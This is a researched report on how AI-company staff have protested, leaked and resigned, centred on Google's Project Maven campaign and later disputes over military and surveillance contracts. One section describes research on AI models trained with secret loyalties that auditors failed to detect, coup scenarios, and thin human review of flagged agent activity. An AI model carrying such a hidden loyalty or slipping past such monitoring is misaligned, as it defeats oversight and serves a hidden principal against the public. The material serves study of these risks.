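# Employee protest, leaks and public resignations at AI companies: the track record

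## What counts as protest, a leak or a public resignation, and why does the record matter?

Employees of AI companies have for years opposed their employers over what the companies build and whom they sell it to. In the best-known early case, in 2018, Google staff campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analyses drone footage. Others have since signed petitions, refused work, passed internal documents to reporters or resigned with public warnings. Much of this has happened at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models.

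Protests, leaks and public resignations can all be called defection, meaning that an employee puts some other duty or interest above the employer's wishes. The term implies no blame. It covers both signing a letter and sending a document to a newspaper, though these differ greatly in what outsiders learn and in what may happen to the employee afterwards.

### The forms of defection

Eight forms recur, roughly in rising order of what they risk and reveal.

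| Form | What the employee does | What outsiders learn | What the employee risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Tells a manager or an internal hotline that something is wrong | Nothing | Standing with managers |
| Refusal to do a task | Declines an assignment but stays in the job | Usually nothing | Promotion, sometimes the job |
| Petition | Signs a letter with colleagues asking for a change | That staff object, and how many | Little for each signatory if many sign; more for organisers |
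| Threat to quit together | Warns leaders, with colleagues, that all will leave unless something changes | How much labour the company could lose | The job, if leaders do not give way |
| Silent resignation | Leaves without giving a reason | That someone left | Salary and shares not yet earned |
| Public resignation | Leaves and criticises the employer or the industry | The criticism, sometimes new facts | The same, plus future jobs and any breach of an exit agreement (a leaving contract that may forbid criticism) |
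| Anonymous leak | Gives internal information to an outsider, usually a reporter | The hidden fact or document | Dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, if the employer finds the source |
| Report to a regulator | Tells a public authority about suspected wrongdoing | Nothing, until the authority acts | Retaliation, which the law may forbid |

The order is only rough. A lone engineer who refuses a task may face worse consequences than one of thousands of signatories, and a report to a regulator may never become public.

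The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished voice, trying to change an objectionable state of affairs, from exit, leaving it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the distinction to AI staff. Petitions and refusals are voice. A silent resignation is only exit, because leaders lose a worker but may not learn why. A threat to quit together combines the two, and its force depends on bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it doesn't agree. Belfield thought AI staff had plenty of bargaining power because companies wanted far more specialists than they could find. At the time, a specialist with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.

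The older literature on public resignation is about government. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017), a commentary on whether officials should quit in protest, draws on *Resignation in Protest*, a 1975 book by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck. The book compares officials who resigned over their misgivings with top officials who disagreed profoundly with policy but kept silent. The commentary's lesson is that nobody who wants high office in Washington again should resign in protest. That lesson may not apply well to AI, because a researcher who leaves one company can apply to its rivals, while a former senior official has only one federal government to return to.

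Whistleblowing overlaps with more than one category in the table. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* uses a definition from the researchers Near and Miceli that social scientists widely accept. Under it, past or present members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them. That person can be a manager, so an internal objection may count. A leak may not count, since an employee who sends a reporter a product's launch date has reported no wrongdoing.

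People often move from one form to another. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and spanned 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. Distrust of internal channels may explain part of that change, and AI companies give some grounds for distrust. According to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, OpenAI's channels ran through the company's own legal team.

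Choosing between a reporter and a regulator is partly a legal question. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper in favour of Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, explains that the bill would let employees give trade secrets to the relevant oversight bodies without breaking their employment contracts, but would still not let them publish those secrets. A regulator, though, may have no rule to enforce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that many whistleblower protections focus on violations of law, and that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn", writing that many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet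 regulated" (quoted by LawAI). xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees report noncompliance anonymously inside the company, but sets a high bar for protection when they go to government agencies, covering only "imminent threats to public safety".

### Open dissent and disclosure

Open dissent means objecting to something people already know about. Disclosure means telling the public or an authority a fact that the employer had kept hidden.

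Two invented cases show the difference between open dissent and disclosure. In the first, a company announces a deal to sell a model to a private prison operator, and 300 of its staff sign a letter asking it to cancel. The letter is open dissent because the deal was already public. In the second, the same company has promised hospitals that it never trains models on their patients' records, but a data engineer finds the records in a training set and sends a list of the files to the privacy regulator. This is disclosure because it reveals something the hospitals might never have found out otherwise.

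To succeed, open protest needs many participants, or ones the company can't easily replace, because its leaders already know the facts and can wait for the anger to pass. Disclosure can succeed with one person who knows the secret and can prove it. People who sign a petition act together and usually risk little, while an engineer who discloses internal files may act alone and break a contract. A petition with many signatures is therefore fairly weak evidence that staff would expose a secret. It shows that many employees will defy their employer when colleagues do so openly, but it is little help in predicting what the few who might know a secret would do.

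Real cases mix dissent and disclosure. At Google, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, workers first leaked information about Project Maven to the media, then signed their open letter after the press reports. A public resignation can also involve either. A departing researcher who calls the company reckless is dissenting, and one who also reveals that leaders overruled a failed safety test is also making a disclosure. Anonymity doesn't make a statement a disclosure. Google and Amazon workers published an anonymous letter against a contract with Israel, as *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) recounts, but the contract was already public knowledge, so the letter was dissent.

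### Who the staff are and what they can see

Employees are often the only people with access to a company's internal practices, as the 2024 letter argued and Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* repeats. But not every employee sees the same practices.

Researchers and engineers work directly with the training data, code and models, so they are the most likely to notice that someone has deliberately altered a model. Policy staff write rules for how models are used and deal with governments. They may know what a chief executive promised a minister but be unable to tell whether a training run has been corrupted. Contractors who label data, by writing sample answers or grading a model's replies, see only their instructions and a narrow set of examples, often without being told what the examples are for.

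Workers differ in power as well as access. Belfield relays a point from the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, about the gap in power between a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and a gig worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Legal protection may not cover the gig worker either. Bommasani and colleagues treat whether to cover contractors as a central question for any AI whistleblower law. They write that including contractors could strengthen accountability but might require companies to set up additional reporting channels.

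Beri and Baker's sample suggests that access matters a lot. At least nine in ten of their whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Almost all knew the general scope of the wrongdoing when they reported it.

### Staff as a check on secret loyalties

Writers on AI risk care about this record largely because of secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the worst case, in which secretly loyal systems pass a military's security tests and later seize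 power for whoever controls them.

Until recently, leaders who wanted such a model would have needed a lot of help. Forethought judged in April 2025 that training a model to deceive took a large amount of technical work and gave crude results, so it would be hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system "without anyone noticing". Anyone who noticed could refuse the work or disclose it. Forethought therefore recommends whistleblower protections as a "failsafe" for cases where other kinds of transparency break down. But this check works only if the people who notice also act, and how AI staff responded to earlier secrets is some of the best evidence of whether they would.

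A human witness matters more if audits can miss a model's secret loyalty, and one experiment suggests that they can. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by its authors, describes how Lamerton and Roger trained narrow secret loyalties into Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models. Auditors who had a realistic level of access and could study only the models' behaviour failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. The experiment also raises a doubt about relying on staff to reveal a loyalty, since it apparently took only two researchers. Many more people work on a company's flagship model, so the comparison is loose, but the number who must know about a loyalty may be smaller than the size of the workforce suggests.

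Some of those people might also handle part of the work without recognising it for what it is. Forethought recommends dividing model development among separate teams so that no one can tamper with a model alone. This creates more potential witnesses, but each sees less of the work.

Automation reduces the number of employees in a position to object. Forethought worries most about a chief executive using AI systems to insert a secret loyalty without involving any employee. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the conditions for this had developed by November 2026. AI agents wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The company's automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still made the consequential decisions, such as whether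 to release a model, but Forethought thinks a secret loyalty would most likely serve senior executives. Kwon and colleagues want strict controls on access to the training process "including for executives" for much the same reason. The record comes from years in which people wrote most of the code, so it may well overstate how much protection staff will provide from now on.

### Secrets that never came out

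The main difficulty with the evidence is that it omits secrets that everyone kept. Suppose a company has ten serious secrets and its staff expose one. The public record would contain one secret and one disclosure, as if staff had exposed everything. People outside the company couldn't count the other nine, so they couldn't tell what share of its secrets came out.

Beri and Baker's sample contains only whistleblowers who succeeded, because reports that changed nothing and wrongdoing that nobody reported often never become public. They tried to compensate by looking, within each case, for colleagues who could have reported but chose not to. That helps a little but still leaves out every organisation in which all the insiders kept quiet.

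Beri and Baker's source lists also favoured famous cases. Only 13% of the 30 whistleblowers reported anonymously, which Beri and Baker attribute to the sampling, since a named whistleblower may make a better news story. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people who expose wrongdoing seldom hide their names.

The record has larger gaps for some forms of defection than for others. People who petition or resign publicly want attention, so a count of those cases is probably close to complete. Most internal objections and silent resignations leave no public trace. Some of these would count in the staff's favour, such as when an engineer objects early and managers drop the plan. Secrets that many people knew and nobody told would count heavily against the staff. Those secrets would be the most direct evidence of whether insiders would expose a secret loyalty. The closest available substitute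 is secrets that came out late, because researchers can work out how many people had known and for how long.

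## How did Google's staff end the company's work on Project Maven?

Google at first kept its work on Project Maven secret from most of its staff. Some of the employees who knew about it objected privately, and when that failed, they told their colleagues. Less than four months later, Google announced that it would let the contract expire.

### The contract and the first complaints

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles and other objects, in as many as 38 categories, and track people as they came and went. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, badly wanted Google to work on it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a history of Maven, says Cukor first tried two of the company's research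 groups. DeepMind never replied and Google Brain showed little interest, so he went to Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers.

Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017. As The Intercept (2018) reported, the company tried to hide its role by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia.

Employees objected almost at once, according to an organiser of the later campaign who spoke to the writer and tech worker Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew about the project. Employees from Google Cloud, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the company's official channels, where human resources and ethics compliance staff dismissed them. The objectors then described the project in a post on Google's internal social network. As a campaigner,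 Kim had reason to portray management as unresponsive, but *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article that drew on interviews with 32 current and former employees, also found that senior engineers had raised the matter internally before most staff heard of it.

The news spread through internal mailing lists in late February. About a week later, in March 2018, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made it public, based on sources Google had not authorised to speak. Google replied that it was only supplying open-source software for a pilot project using unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

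The earliest objectors went to their managers first and then to their colleagues. By the time the story reached reporters, many people at Google already knew it.

### The petition, the resignations and the leaked emails

Once the contract was in the open, the employees who had written the internal post helped write a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work. Kim recalled that the letter had about a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. At a company-wide meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice staff had beyond putting questions to executives. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being allowed to ask was itself a voice, one that few companies would offer. Kim said almost everyone who heard this answer found it out of touch. Another five or six hundred people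 signed that day, and about a thousand the next.

The organisers then made sure somebody asked about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting. They also kept a list of colleagues who had quit over the project and circulated mocking memes. Executives began using the memes to gauge opinion. Management held three long meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, where any employee could comment.

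The petition reached the newspapers in early April, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo reported that the total was close to 4,000 by May and that about a dozen employees were resigning. It called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

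The employees who resigned gave several reasons, not all of them about Maven. Some thought that people rather than algorithms should do work that might end in a killing, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others were angrier about executives, who they said had become more secretive and less willing to listen. Some were also bothered by Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, told Kowitt that it was "such a betrayal".

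These numbers were small relative to the size of the company. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) put 4,000 signatures at roughly 5% of full-time staff, which implies about 80,000 full-time employees. The table uses that total for every row. The last row covers the nine engineers whose refusal is described later in this section.

| Action | People | Share of staff | Roughly one in |
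|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by early April 2018 | 3,100 | 3.9% | 26 |
| Signed by May 2018 | 4,000 | 5% | 20 |
| Signed in the end | 5,000 | 6% | 16 |
| Resigned | 12 | 0.015% | 6,700 |
| Refused to build the "air gap" | 9 | 0.011% | 8,900 |

The shares are approximate. Moguldom, a small news site, put Google's staff at 70,000, which would raise the April share to 4.4%. Tarnoff wrote of "dozens" of resignations rather than one dozen, but even three dozen would be fewer than one employee in 2,000. More than a hundred employees signed the petition for each one who resigned, or more than three hundred if only a dozen resigned. About 19 in 20 employees did neither, though some of them may have agreed with the petition and kept quiet.

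Greene had meanwhile told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Doubts about that account grew in April, when a defence official described Maven to the trade publication Defense One as a "pathfinder" that might lead to more Pentagon work for Google, as Fortune (2018) reported. On 31 May The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had told colleagues in September 2017 that the company would get $15 million over 18 months, and that she expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She also tied Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently referring to JEDI, a planned cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

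Staff already knew about the contract before this second disclosure, but they learned from the emails that executives had privately expected it to become much bigger than staff had been told. Kim thought that exposing this hurt the leadership as much as anything else the organisers did.

Greene told Google Cloud staff on 1 June, the day after the emails appeared, that the company would not seek another contract when the current one ended. Leaks had already exposed the true value of the contract when she admitted a week later, in an internal email seen by Bloomberg, that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She wrote that she would once have corrected it to staff sooner, but had feared that the correction would leak and start another round of news stories.

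### The Group of Nine

Earlier in 2018, nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. It would have let a government agency keep its data on hardware that nobody else used. The engineers did not want Google's technology to help the government wage war. They refused work that would help Google win future military contracts, not work on Maven itself.

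Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope. Like-minded colleagues came to call them the Group of Nine and treated them as heroes.

Google needed the air gap because its federal security rating was lower than its rivals'. Its "Moderate" rating was enough for almost 80% of government cloud contracts, but Amazon and Microsoft had "High" ratings and could hold sensitive or classified data. Without an air gap and similar measures, Google would have struggled to win parts of JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion. Nine people were therefore holding up work that the company needed for the contract. The petition, with its thousands of signatures, embarrassed Google but did not disrupt its products.

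Belfield treats military AI as a bargain among three "veto players", meaning parties who must all agree before anything changes. Employees were the third, because somebody had to agree to write the software, but the government and the company's managers seem to have thought they were the only two. Belfield thought employees drew strength from the shortage of specialists and from products that needed constant upkeep. Google also sold to the general public, so it had more to fear from bad publicity than a company like Palantir, a data-analysis firm that relies on a few large clients. Belfield thought the lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements weakened the employees' position.

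But scarce skill can't be the whole explanation. Bloomberg noted that an air gap is not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have given the job to other engineers. The nine were probably protected by their standing in the company, since overruling them might have started a much larger fight. Hölzle had faced a similar situation in 2013, when several engineers threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped with the government surveillance Edward Snowden revealed. A former executive who attended that meeting said Hölzle had voiced support for them.

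Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal was a catalyst for the larger protests, though people who admired the group might be inclined to think so. If the employees were right, the nine may have achieved more by emboldening colleagues than by delaying the air gap. By late June 2018 it was unclear whether Google still planned to build it. In October the company dropped out of the bidding for JEDI. It gave its new AI principles as a reason, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, but its weak position on security may have made the contract easier to give up.

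### Did the protest cause the decision?

Google's leaders gave somewhat different accounts. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) cites three people who said Greene told staff on 1 June that Google would not choose to pursue Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Pichai later played down the pressure. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a New York Times conference, adding that he had listened to the people actually building AI. As chief executive, he had an obvious interest in not rewarding petitions. Yet even on his account employees influenced the decision, and some of the protesters may well have been among those he listened to, since dozens of senior engineers had signed the letter.

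Greene's word "backlash" could also cover bad press, which executives had worried about. In the September 2017 emails, Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, warned against letting the media pick up the idea that Google was secretly building AI weapons. But bad press is hard to treat as a rival explanation, because reporters depended on Google's staff for the story. Employees told Conger and Cameron about the contract, and the staff's petition and resignations then gave newspapers something to write about for three months. *Clash of cultures?*, a commentary in the defence trade publication C4ISRNET, argued that Google pulled out partly because its employees got their version of the story out before its marketing team did.

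In May a group of scholars published a letter supporting the employees, and more than 700 had signed it by the time of Greene's announcement. One was Terry Winograd, who had supervised the Google founder Larry Page as a doctoral student. Kim said the letter had a "massive effect", particularly on Li, who was also a professor at Stanford. It probably made the campaign harder to dismiss as naive, but the scholars were responding to a protest already under way.

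Fear of losing recruits is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is weaker. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith, which is a problem for a company competing for scarce specialists. Belfield also cites a small survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. But neither Greene nor Pichai mentioned recruitment in the remarks that reporters quoted.

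The contract was small enough for Google to give up, but its size doesn't explain why Google did so, because it had been just as small in September 2017, when executives wanted it as a way into much larger deals. Google stood to lose that future business, but it kept open the possibility of other military work. It also gave up as little as it could on the contract itself, letting it lapse instead of cancelling it, so the work continued until 2019.

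Google's leaders may also have been divided already. ITPro's *A retrospective on Diane Greene's tenure as Google Cloud CEO* describes reported tension between Greene and Pichai over Maven. If Pichai had doubts from the start, the staff may have faced less resistance than it seemed from outside.

The protest was very probably necessary to end Google's work on Project Maven. Google defended the contract from March through May. The contract did not change in that time, but more employees objected to it, and they and the public learned more about it. Leaks and sympathetic experts also helped the staff, and Google had little to lose by conceding. A campaign against a more valuable product might have failed with just as many signatures.

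### What became of Maven and of Google's pledge

The Pentagon continued the project without Google but kept using some of its technology. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another company then maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

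Cukor had meanwhile turned to Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps officers choose targets. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that every US combatant command was using the system and that it was supporting operations against Iran.

The protest may have slowed the Pentagon down. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for a delay that he argued cost lives in 2021, when a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. One contractor's departure is weak evidence for that claim. Kraus recounts that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and that the project still spread to over 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest.

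The main result inside Google was a set of AI principles, which the company published on 7 June 2018. Pichai called them "concrete standards", Digital Trends reported. They ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Peter Asaro, one of the academics behind the letter of support, objected that countries disagree about what the surveillance norms are. Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* quotes his criticism that even Maven might pass such a test, depending on who interpreted it.

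The larger weakness was that Google had made the promise to itself and could withdraw it. In February 2025 the company removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. A blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to the newsletter Memorandum. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, over the objections of hundreds of staff.

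By then it was also harder to repeat what the Maven organisers had done. Laura Nolan told Fortune that after 2018 Google shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which had carried the news about Maven (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). She added that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. Belfield had warned in 2020 that AI workers would lose bargaining power if the supply of specialists caught up with demand. Laura Nolan believes companies now also hope that AI itself could replace some of their engineers, which Belfield did not foresee.

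## What have staff protests achieved since Project Maven?

Since Project Maven, staff have protested against contracts larger than Maven but won smaller concessions. Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, and OpenAI agreed to reopen parts of a Pentagon deal in 2026. Google and Amazon have gone ahead with the main government contracts that their staff opposed. Nearly all of these protests were open dissent about deals the press had already reported. Microsoft's concession was the clearest, and it came only after a leak had made new information public.

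### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud computing to its public bodies. Workers at both companies asked them to cancel it because they feared the Israeli military would use the technology against Palestinians. They made the request first in an anonymous letter and later through a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's tools for detecting faces, tracking objects and judging sentiment were available to Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

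The terms of the Nimbus contract made this campaign harder than the one against Maven. Google could simply let the Maven contract lapse, but the Nimbus contract forbids both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to a particular part of the government. This rules out even the obvious compromise of continuing to serve civilian ministries but not the military.

On 16 April 2024 protesters against Google's Nimbus contract held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people by the organisers' count, roughly four times as many as Gizmodo had counted resigning over Maven. The company said all those dismissed had taken part in the disruption, but the organisers said some had only been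 nearby.

Milder dissent was no more effective. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She instead posted links to news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide" and cited a rule against aggressive language.

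### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft staff ran a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service, to get Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military and government. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and Microsoft ended their employment. A month later Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

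In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation based partly on leaked Microsoft documents. They reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a new review. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four workers over protests on its premises. On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because the company did not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

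The disclosure was probably the main reason Microsoft acted. The campaign had gone on for more than a year without any such result, and Microsoft acted about seven weeks after the investigation appeared. The disclosure allowed it to enforce an existing rule against a single customer, with little effect on its other business in Israel. The protests may have made the report harder to ignore, and some of its sources worked at Microsoft. But the company did not accept the protesters' demand, and most of its work for the Israeli military continued.

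### Amazon's AI plans and Google's immigration contracts

In late November 2025, over 1,000 Amazon employees made a much broader complaint in an open letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, criticising what they called a "warp-speed approach to AI development". *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that they wanted a public plan to run every data centre on renewable energy and a role for staff in deciding how the company uses AI. They also wanted a promise that Amazon's AI would not be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

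Amazon offered the signatories no concessions. It called the claim that it had abandoned its climate goals "categorically false", citing two nuclear energy agreements and more than 600 renewable energy projects. On job losses, it pointed to a memo in which a senior executive had described AI as a way for companies to innovate faster.

The letter put little pressure on the company. Amazon employs about 1.53 million people, so roughly one in 1,500 had signed. The signers ranged from IT support technicians to cashiers at Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, and few could have delayed an AI project by refusing to work on it. None gave their names, perhaps because Amazon had announced 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before. The letter covered climate, jobs and surveillance, so there was no single decision for Jassy to reverse.

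In February 2026, hundreds of Google employees made a narrower demand, asking the company to disclose and end its business with the immigration agencies. Officers of the Department of Homeland Security had shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, the month before. Google had less to lose by agreeing than Microsoft or Amazon, which were larger suppliers to the department. But Turner (2026) writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the company ignored a large petition on the subject.

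Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had already decided that petitions, sit-ins and even mass resignations would not work. He reasoned that Google could do without 100 ordinary engineers but might give way to ten people it couldn't replace, or possibly to one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. At Dean's suggestion, Turner wrote to the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none of them replied. Before he could meet Dean, a dispute over military AI had overtaken the immigration campaign.

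### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its existing contract's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company to agree by 27 February or he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut its products out of military contracts.

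A group of organisers with no ties to any AI company responded with an open letter for staff at Google and OpenAI, called "We Will Not Be Divided". Signatories asked both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, since each had reason to agree to its terms if it expected the other to. They thought leaders at both companies might find it easier to hold out if staff stated their position openly.

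By the Thursday evening before the deadline, the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). It had more than 450 when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories had given their names, and the organisers had checked that all of them were current employees. After the Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic, the number rose to nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

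Meanwhile, Turner was collecting signatures for a private petition to Dean to show him that staff would support him if he opposed a deal. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two.

### OpenAI's deal and Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

On the day of the deadline, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It named limits against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but it had also accepted wording that allowed "all lawful use". Altman could argue that he had kept to the limits the signatories wanted, but he had not met their other request, to stand together with the company's rivals.

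Researchers at OpenAI objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman publicly apologised, called the deal sloppy and opportunistic, and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The protest may have gained something, because Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, though the company had published only a small part of it. Staff and customers complained at the same time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which group Altman was responding to.

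At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement, announcing in early March that she had left on principle. Early reports called her OpenAI's head of robotics, but the company said she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, which someone else led. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) includes the correction.

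Kalinowski wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance without a judge's oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her main complaint was that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining its limits. She expressed respect for Altman and revealed nothing the company had hidden, so her resignation was open dissent. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026).

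### Google's classified contract

Google had not yet signed, and for a few weeks the staff seemed to have some influence over the outcome. On 9 March employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in an amicus brief, which lets outsiders advise a court. The New York Times reported nine days later that the brief had made some officials wary of Google, because they remembered that it had pulled out of Maven and worried that it might do so again. Turner thinks the brief helped to stall the negotiations, which would mean that the protesters influenced the Pentagon more than their own employer.

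Turner also used holiday time to write 25 pages of contract terms that he thought Google's leaders could sign. The terms would rule out targeting without human control but allow uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Leaders could overrule it, but would have to report every such decision to all AI staff once a year. At lunch with Turner on 17 March, Dean did not take up the idea of leading such a body. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received an assessment from them. Senior managers had told him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

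In late April reports leaked that Google was close to doing that. On Monday 27 April more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* reported that about two-fifths of them worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud division. Later counts exceeded 600, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents. About a third stayed anonymous.

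The signatories opposed all classified work on the grounds that Google could not enforce a ban on any particular use. The Pentagon's classified networks aren't connected to Google's own systems, so the company can't see what officers ask its models or what they do with the answers.

News that Google had signed broke the same day. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., because Google had not told its staff. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". According to Beatrice Nolan, it states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto how the Pentagon uses the models, and it must adjust any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

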